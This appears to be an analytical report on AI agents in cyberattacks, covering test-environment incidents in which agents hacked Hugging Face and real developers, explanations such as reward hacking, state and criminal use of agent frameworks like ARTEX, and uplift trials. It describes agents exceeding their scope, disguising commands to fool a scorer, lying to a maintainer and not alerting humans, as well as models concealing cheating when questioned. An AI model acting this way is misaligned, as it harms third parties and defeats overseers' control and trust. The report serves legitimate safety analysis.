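OpenAI's report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found a stranger motive. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate, for any of their tasks, the secret string that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success, so they could have passed by submitting it.

They did not, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked for days to get around a check that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the check worked.

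Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
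| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced them, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The figure of 97 is so high that a moderate error rate would not change the main finding, but the smaller numbers are less reliable.

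Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One carried on after writing "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised machine because that would be social engineering, but these were exceptions. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

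The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised which command it had run by making it look like a different one. These were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automatic scorer. The investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people at OpenAI, though they admit that successful deception would be hard to detect.

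Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, several agents deliberately risked ruining their own attempts in order to learn something that might help the others. Most had little budget left or believed their attempt had already failed, so they were not giving up much. But one agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left. An agent that cared only about its own score would have less reason to do this. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, and it thinks this training carried over to a situation where the agents were supposed to work alone.

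### AISI's test on the open internet

In AISI's July test, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. They therefore did not have to escape from anything to get online. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but it contained no rules for what they could do on the internet.

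AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. At least one such action occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%), 1 of the 35 Sol runs (about 3%), and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent events.

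That agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used accounts for several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the change. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an honest mistake, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes.

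The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* cites AISI's finding that earlier versions could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had accepted the code and somebody had run it. The last version depended on an address inside the cyber range, so it would not have worked anywhere else. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on people being careful.

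It is unclear what the agent thought it was doing, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. The agent wrote that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably real. But it also concluded from a few coincidences that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise.

AISI's prompts contributed to the problem. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

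### A simulated version, and a contradiction

In September, AISI reported results from a safer version of this situation that simulated the people and projects outside the agent's scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding notes that Astra, too, created fake identities.

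OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and a tempting way to exceed its authority. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, exceeded its authority 48.2% of the time and Astra 0.0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to circumvent controls in realistic office and browsing tasks.

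Both results could be accurate. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models start such an attack in 40% of runs, but Sol completes one in six of them and Astra completes three in four. Sol would then finish an attack in about 7% of runs and Astra in 30%, close to the figures AISI found, even though they were equally willing to try. Publishing attempts and completions separately would therefore be useful.

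The two tests also give models opportunities for different kinds of violation. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had just studied closely, and it changed several stages of Astra's training. The model may have learned to avoid that kind of violation without learning to avoid others. A score of 0.0% also doesn't rule out failures. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 1%. On balance, AISI's result is a good reason to doubt that better training had solved the problem by September.

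### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic found similar behaviour when it looked for it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches at the end of July. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved, in misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and it ran on 15 systems. This went further than the supply-chain attack AISI found, in which the maintainer refused the code. Because the evaluations were misconfigured, a misunderstanding by the models is more plausible here than in the Hugging Face case, where the instructions were clear.

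Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports. METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases include escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that users did not want. This category is much wider than hacking, so not all 44 are attacks. The collection is probably also incomplete, since OpenAI and AISI each discovered the full extent of their own incidents only when they reviewed old transcripts.

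The next table includes a less dramatic case from OpenAI's training runs in May, which is important for deciding between the possible explanations.

| | OpenAI training run, May | Hugging Face, July | AISI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent had to do** | Complete a spreadsheet | Exploit a specified flaw in a test program | Find protected data in a simulated network |
| **Conditions** | No internet access, though the task needed online files | Product safeguards off; isolated from the internet | Cyber classifiers off; open internet |
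| **What it was after** | The missing files | Mainly information about the scorer | A way to solve the range |
| **What it did without permission** | Attacked the shared package server | Broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Targeted real developers |
| **Harm** | None; the attack failed | Loss of credentials, private code and data | None found |

### Calculation, habit or misunderstanding?

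OpenAI's main explanation is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. When it reviewed the training of the models involved, it found examples that could have taught them to do this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and it received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It took full control of its machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

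Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, even when the designers didn't mean to reward it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the main model involved in the attack.

Reward hacking is compatible with the argument from Omohundro and Bostrom. Reward hacking describes what the agents were pursuing, a passing score, and the instrumental argument explains why they might want access to other people's systems to get one. A reader who commented on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, combined the two explanations. In the reader's view, the agents were trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so.

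It is harder to say whether the agents attacked Hugging Face because they judged that it would help, like the agent in the toy example, or because training had given them a habit of probing whatever they could reach. The concentration on unsolved tasks fits the toy example well, because the threshold for breaking in is lowest when honest work has no chance. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the attack when they had more room to reason. But a habit of probing could also produce both patterns, because an agent that is stuck for longer has more time to probe.

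Other evidence suggests that the agents attacked out of habit. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. An agent that was calculating carefully would also have tested its belief about the scorer before hundreds of agents spent days on it. The agents did run some experiments on the scorer, but they never learned that the check did not exist. The explanation is probably a mixture of habit and calculation, in which training made the agents quick to look for unauthorised routes and they then reasoned quite competently about how to use them.

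Third, the agents may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Testers had told them to hack, given them hacking tools and removed the usual safeguards, and some of the tasks were broken. A human contractor could also overstep in those conditions. This explanation is somewhat plausible in AISI's case, where the instructions did not cover the internet and the agent mistook real developers for part of the exercise. Its denials look like deliberate deception of a real person, but it might have written the same thing if it thought it was playing the attacker in a fictional scenario.

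Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the instructions limited the agents to one flaw and many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope before joining it. The spreadsheet case is also hard to explain this way, because nobody had told that agent to hack anything. It attacked the server in front of it because it could not open some files. The behaviour can therefore occur outside a hacking test, although a hacking test with hundreds of broken tasks and thousands of agents made it far more destructive.

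These explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding, but a habit would require changes to training, including fewer impossible tasks and fewer rewards for cheating. If capable agents attack because they calculate that it serves their goal, developers also need barriers that keep working as the agents become more skilled.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

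The explanations predict different results, so researchers could compare them by changing one feature of a test at a time and measuring how often agents act outside their permitted limits.

| Change to the test | If agents calculate | If it is a habit | If they misunderstand the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace impossible tasks with solvable ones | Large fall | Smaller fall | Little change |
| Show agents that outside access cannot affect their score | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
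| State that certain systems are real and off limits | Little change, unless they expect a penalty | Little change | Large fall |
| Give the same model better hacking tools | More attempts | Little change | Little change |

The last row is the most direct test of the toy example. Comparing Sol with Astra can't replace it, because the two models differ in training as well as skill. The predictions are also rough, since a well-trained model might obey an explicit prohibition simply because it was trained to.

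OpenAI has done something close to the third experiment. In its follow-up tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This is encouraging for ordinary users, since a hundredfold drop from Sol's 48.2% would mean that it exceeded its authority in about one in 200 of these tempting tasks. But the result does not settle the explanation, because OpenAI changed both the instructions and the surrounding software. And since agents in the original attack were not mistaken about being out of bounds, the new instructions may work by making the rule more prominent.

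Asking agents afterwards what they did is unlikely to help much. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports on AISI tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat, at rates of 12.6% for Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned them later, the models often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning agents write while working is better evidence, but it can leave out what drives a decision, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

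The most informative experiments would use the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident, a sensible precaution that left outsiders with only transcripts to study. METR now wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. With saved versions from different points in training, investigators could check when the model became ready to break into systems. This readiness might have grown as the model was rewarded more for cheating, as we would expect if it were a learned habit, or appeared only once the model was skilled enough for break-ins to work.

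## How criminals and state groups have used AI models

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but since at least 2025 some criminals and spies have deliberately had AI models carry out part of their attacks. Only the attackers have a complete record of any such operation. An AI company can read what its own customers asked for, an incident-response firm can examine the victim's machines, and researchers occasionally read the contents of a server that an attacker left open. This evidence is usually missing either what the AI did or whether the attack worked.

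### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions, such as whether to move from scanning a target to breaking in.

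The model also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and connected it to open-source penetration-testing programs. Claude ran commands itself and selected both the next steps and the data to collect. According to Anthropic, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

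Security researchers criticised the original report for leaving out technical traces, such as the internet addresses and files the attackers used, which other defenders could have searched for on their own networks. Without these traces, outsiders could not check how many break-ins succeeded or how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90%. The later study partly addresses this criticism by naming some of the group's techniques, but it comes from the same company and relies on the same logs.

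The percentage would be hard to interpret even if outsiders could check it. An agent makes thousands of small requests, so it will nearly always account for most of the actions in an attack. A person who picks 30 targets and approves each break-in takes a tiny share of the actions but makes several of the most important choices. GTG-1002 therefore falls somewhere between an assisted and a delegated attack, closer to the second.

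### What 832 banned accounts asked Claude to do

GTG-1002 was the highest-risk attacker Anthropic had seen. To study more ordinary attackers, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only those banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to match with ATT&CK techniques, so the sample leaves out attackers who asked one suspicious question and left. It also leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to notice.

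| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---:|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network they had already entered. Claude may have been bad at lateral movement, but it's also possible that many attackers never got into a network, or that they used ordinary tools or another company's model once inside. The data don't show which of these explanations is right.

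#### Why the risk score adds instead of multiplying

The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker requested, and the observed or potential impact.

Security teams traditionally multiply such factors. Suppose threat, the model's contribution and impact each get a score between 0 and 1 and count equally (my simplification). A man with clear criminal intent scores 0.9 for threat. Claude helps him write working malware, which scores 0.9 for the model's contribution. But there is no sign that he has used the malware or even picked a victim, so he scores 0 for impact.

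- Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0.
- Adding gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8 out of 3, or 60 out of 100.

Multiplication makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because malware that nobody releases does no damage. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve a defender's attention, and this man's clearly does. Adding means that an account can get a high score even if no attack took place. Guru and colleagues accept this and state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

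#### What the rise in risk means

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Because of how the score works, the increase is not evidence that more attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues also say that better detection may explain some of it.

The attackers' requests did change a little. Requests for help finding accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help automatically copying data out rose by 6.2%. Requests for help with capability development fell by 12%, and those for phishing fell by 8.6%. The median attacker used the model for 16 techniques in each half of the year. These changes are small compared with the jump in the risk ratings. If many accounts were already close to the line between low and medium risk, a small change in behaviour could have moved a lot of them across it, so I trust the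 direction of the trend more than its size.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of how dangerous it was. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Technical skill was also only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software around the model that let the agent link one stage of the attack to the next.

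### A criminal zero-day, probably written with AI

Google's Threat Intelligence Group draws on the prompts of Google's own customers, Mandiant's work inside breached organisations, and its own research into attackers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a zero-day exploit held by an attacker, the first that the group believes was developed with AI.

Several prominent criminal groups planned to use a zero-day exploit against many victims at once. The exploit was a Python script that got around two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The exploit was less powerful than "zero-day" may suggest, because the attacker first needed a valid username and password.

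Google inferred the use of AI from the script itself, without a transcript of anyone asking a model for help. The script had long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a tidy textbook style. It also gave the flaw a severity score, which the model had apparently made up, since undisclosed flaws have no official score. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini.

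The evidence that AI wrote the script is much stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. A made-up severity score is a good sign that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google argues that AI also found the flaw, partly because the programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and models are good at noticing logic errors of this kind. That makes AI discovery plausible, but people find such errors too.

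The same report describes state groups that use models for more routine work. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google also found large amounts of AI-generated filler in malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, meant to make the code look harmless. The filler in one program included 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

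By September, Google had found AI agents carrying out more of a break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to build a set of agents there. The agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed problems without a human operator.

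### The exploit_agent server

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting a vulnerability "without a human in the loop for the first time". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several models, some commercial and some running locally.

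The framework compares a web application's code before and after a patch to find the flaw that was fixed, then drafts an exploit and runs it. Its exploits therefore target n-days, which are flaws that are already publicly known.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and for installing *webshells*, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Other scripts removed webshells that rival attackers had left behind. The traces of victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

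Google does not conclude from these facts that the AI broke into French websites and stole the data. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that the company has not explicitly established that an exploit from the framework led to any of the stolen data. The operator could have taken it with the password-guessing scripts or with an exploit somebody else had written. A comment in a configuration file describes the system as a "pilot", so it may have been new when Google found it.

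We also don't know how many sites the operator breached. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google published neither a total nor a verified list of victims. The framework had been analysing Spectra, a plugin for WordPress websites, among other targets, but this does not show that anyone attacked sites that use it. Some comments on the server were in Russian, which is weak evidence of the operator's identity, since many people can write Russian and anyone can copy a comment.

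The harm from a campaign against PaperCut, a brand of print-management software, is well established, unlike the harm from exploit_agent. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* cites the security company GreyNoise on the campaign, which began four days after the disclosure of two PaperCut flaws and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker went from a first foothold to control of a network within minutes. GreyNoise could say only that the attacker probably used AI, whereas the use of AI is well established in the exploit_agent case.

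### ARTEX, a hacking framework anyone can download

Most of the attacks that used AI agents and that investigators described in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 released it in July as a free penetration-testing tool. Users connect it to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or another company, because it has no model of its own.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* relays Microsoft's description of how ARTEX works. The attacker defines the targets, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the system can check. "Planner" agents choose the next steps, and "worker" agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. Another agent writes up the results for the attacker, with instructions for repeating each step.

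Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October because of the attacks, but too late to stop it spreading. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants of it.

#### The FBI's alert

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. As Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports, the bureau had traced malicious use back to August. The targets included banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing the target to gaining privileged access. The FBI's most concrete example of harm is an attack on South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

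Attackers compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, and used it to target its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* report that the FBI alert's figure of more than 2,250 customer environments refers to attempted sign-ins. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access" to those environments, but nobody has confirmed 2,250 breaches. The alert also doesn't name any hospital or government department that attackers broke into with ARTEX.

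Microsoft blames the ConnectWise attack on Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes how such groups use the framework. In one operation, Storm-0940 tried common passwords on many Microsoft 365 accounts, making more than 151,000 failed attempts at a rate of up to 2,900 a minute. In another case, an agent searched public code for secrets that developers had left there by mistake, and five minutes later it was copying data from the cloud storage where a victim kept passwords and keys.

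Microsoft found no new attack techniques in any of this. It also found that ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default, so defenders have a chance to detect it if they are watching at the right moment.

#### How much the operators did themselves

Vapor Panda, an espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, ran the best-documented ARTEX campaign. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of them and kept operating inside, though there may be others it could not see.

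CrowdStrike recovered transcripts that show much of what the agents and their human operator each did. The agents chose commands and tried another route when one failed. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit that AISI set for each attempt on its earlier ranges. But an operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent old authentication keys from a 2022 file and told it that another key came from a 2024 leak. The agent used the keys skilfully, but it probably would not have got in without them.

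Kaspersky, another security company, investigated attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that used a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its foothold within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. Gaining control of the main administrator accounts took another three to four days. Much of the gain was therefore in speed after the break-in, a stage where few of Anthropic's banned accounts had used Claude.

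Some operators leave nearly all the work to AI agents. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally exposed their databases. In a campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further prompts. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 per objective, and reported 230 findings, including some serious vulnerabilities.

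The campaign earned nothing. In some cases, an exchange's server confirmed receiving a request, and the agents concluded that they had stolen the money. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude had similarly reported passwords that didn't work. Such mistakes matter less if a person checks the results, as GTG-1002's operators did, so a lack of human checking may partly explain why the most autonomous campaign in this group failed.

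The same databases give some evidence on whether refusals stop attackers. Check Point saw safeguards block requests only when an operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model. DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often in the databases, and three of the ten installations had American models configured.

### Late-2026 attacks on governments

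The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in November 2026 that it had responded to numerous incidents involving frameworks like ARTEX at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure (Help Net Security, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026). Because the agency dealt with the incidents itself, its statement is good evidence that such attacks take place. But it gave no exact number, and an incident can be anything from a failed attempt to a serious breach.

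The best-known case is the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The department detected the attack on the night of 26 November and took a range of services offline. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that this was a precaution, that payments continued as normal, and that the department had found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal details. At that point, officials had not mentioned AI.

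Two days later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. He cited the "speed and nature of the activity" once the attack became apparent, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*.

Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary scripts can also try thousands of passwords a minute. Stronger evidence would be signs that the attacker adapted between attempts, such as by reading an unusual error message and finding a way around it within seconds. "Nature" may refer to something like this, but the government has not said so. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has named no tool, method or culprit, and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Burnham may well be right, since the NCSC had seen a marked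 rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but investigators have not publicly confirmed his claim.

Infosecurity Magazine lists an attack on the European Commission among the reported uses of ARTEX. Its headline says the Commission confirmed that an "AI-driven" attack had taken its systems offline. A victim's confirmation is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but "AI-driven" is a loose term. It could describe both Vapor Panda's attack, in which the operator supplied stolen keys and steered the agents, and the cryptocurrency theft, in which the thief set some goals and left.

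AI's exact share in an attack may not matter much to someone protecting a government network. The NCSC found that the frameworks exploited weaknesses that were not new and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. They did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues".

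### Blind spots in the record

AI companies can see only their own users' activity. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts is the most detailed available, but it covers Claude, while the criminals in Check Point's databases mostly used DeepSeek. If misuse of Claude fell next year, Anthropic couldn't tell whether attackers had given up on AI or switched to another company's models. No company has records of how attackers use models they run on their own machines, like some of those behind exploit_agent.

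Outside researchers mostly find careless or noisy attackers. Check Point learned about ten operators who had misconfigured their databases, and Google found exploit_agent on a server that should not have been open. A careful group with a quiet agent could be missing from the record. AI attacks therefore seem noisy partly because of how researchers find them, although Microsoft's finding about ARTEX's default settings suggests that the most popular tool is in fact noisy.

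Even an attacker's own files can mislead, because AI agents exaggerate. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes decoys that Amazon set up to look like AI model services. Agents searching for such services to use sent the decoys their own campaign records. Amazon could read what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere but could not verify it.

Attacks are also hard to attribute. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state, probably carried out the attacks on South Korean banks, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Microsoft has seen at least six groups use ARTEX, some linked to China and others to North Korea. Investigators often recognise a group partly by its tools, which works less well when spies, gangs and lone criminals all download the same one.

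Several of these cases were "firsts", each of something different. The list goes back at least to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which announced a "new operational phase" because attackers had begun deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs.

| Date | Announced by | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google | Malware in real operations that uses AI to alter itself while running |
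| November 2025 | Anthropic | An agent that links many stages of an espionage campaign, with people making a few key decisions |
| May 2026 | Google | A zero-day exploit that criminals probably developed with AI |
| November 2026 | Google | A system that finds and exploits flaws with no human involved |

TechRadar's headline described the last of these as "the first fully autonomous cyberattack", which is a bigger claim than Google made. Google described automation of the search for a flaw and its exploitation, but a full attack also involves choosing victims, moving through their networks and making use of what is there. About two weeks earlier, Google analyst Rohit Nambiar had told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human in the loop. Google may have found the server after he spoke, or he may have meant whole intrusions.

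Google seems to think that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks have not happened yet. In the same November report, it predicted that they would emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google's short post announcing the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, is less careful and also advertises the company's AI security product.

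## Trials that measure how much AI helps human attackers

Records of real attacks often show what people used AI for, but rarely whether they would have failed without it. Vapor Panda's agents got into a Greek government body with keys their operator supplied, and a skilled intruder with the same keys might have got in without agents. Controlled trials are a better way to measure how much AI helps, because researchers can give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results.

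The main trial so far, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI, found surprisingly little benefit from 2025 chatbots. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to a 2026 agent, which solved all of them.

### How to calculate uplift

Uplift is the difference between two chances of success:

Uplift = P(success with AI and other tools) − P(success with the other tools alone)

Suppose 20% of novices can break into a test server using a search engine and standard hacking tools, and 40% can if they also have an AI model. The *absolute* uplift is 20 percentage points. The *relative* uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, which here is a factor of two. The two measures can rank the same cases differently.

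| Attacker and task | Without AI | With AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice, unpatched server | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2× |
| Expert, unpatched server | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06× |
| Novice, hardened network | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10× |

The expert gains little by either measure because experts nearly always succeed without AI. On the hardened network, the absolute uplift is less than one percentage point, but if 10,000 novices each tried once, successful attacks would rise from 10 to 100. Relative uplift is therefore often more useful for assessing rare attacks that do a lot of damage. An administrator who wants to know whether the next attack on her server will work should care more about the absolute figure.

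Neither figure measures how many people try. If AI also persuaded twice as many novices to attack the hardened network, there would be 200 successes instead of 100.

Measured uplift also depends on what the attacker could use instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and found that control groups vary widely. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. The same model could help a novice much more than a search engine would, slightly more than a hired hacker would and no more than last year's model. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its new model adds little because its previous one is already available.

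Uplift can be negative. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down by 20%.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

AISI wanted to know how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, conducted between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

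RAND compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete operation. The chains covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
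| Gain in completion rate with AI, easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who finished | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

Most of the estimated gains in completing a chain were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. The speed figures also cover only people who finished, so they can understate how much the AI helped. If a chatbot helps a slow novice finish in seven hours when he would otherwise have given up, his time makes the AI group look slower. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish in each group may not be.

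Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If Marlow Freight's attackers had been beginners, a chatbot might have helped them understand a scan of the gateway and decide where to start, but it might not have helped them much once they were inside.

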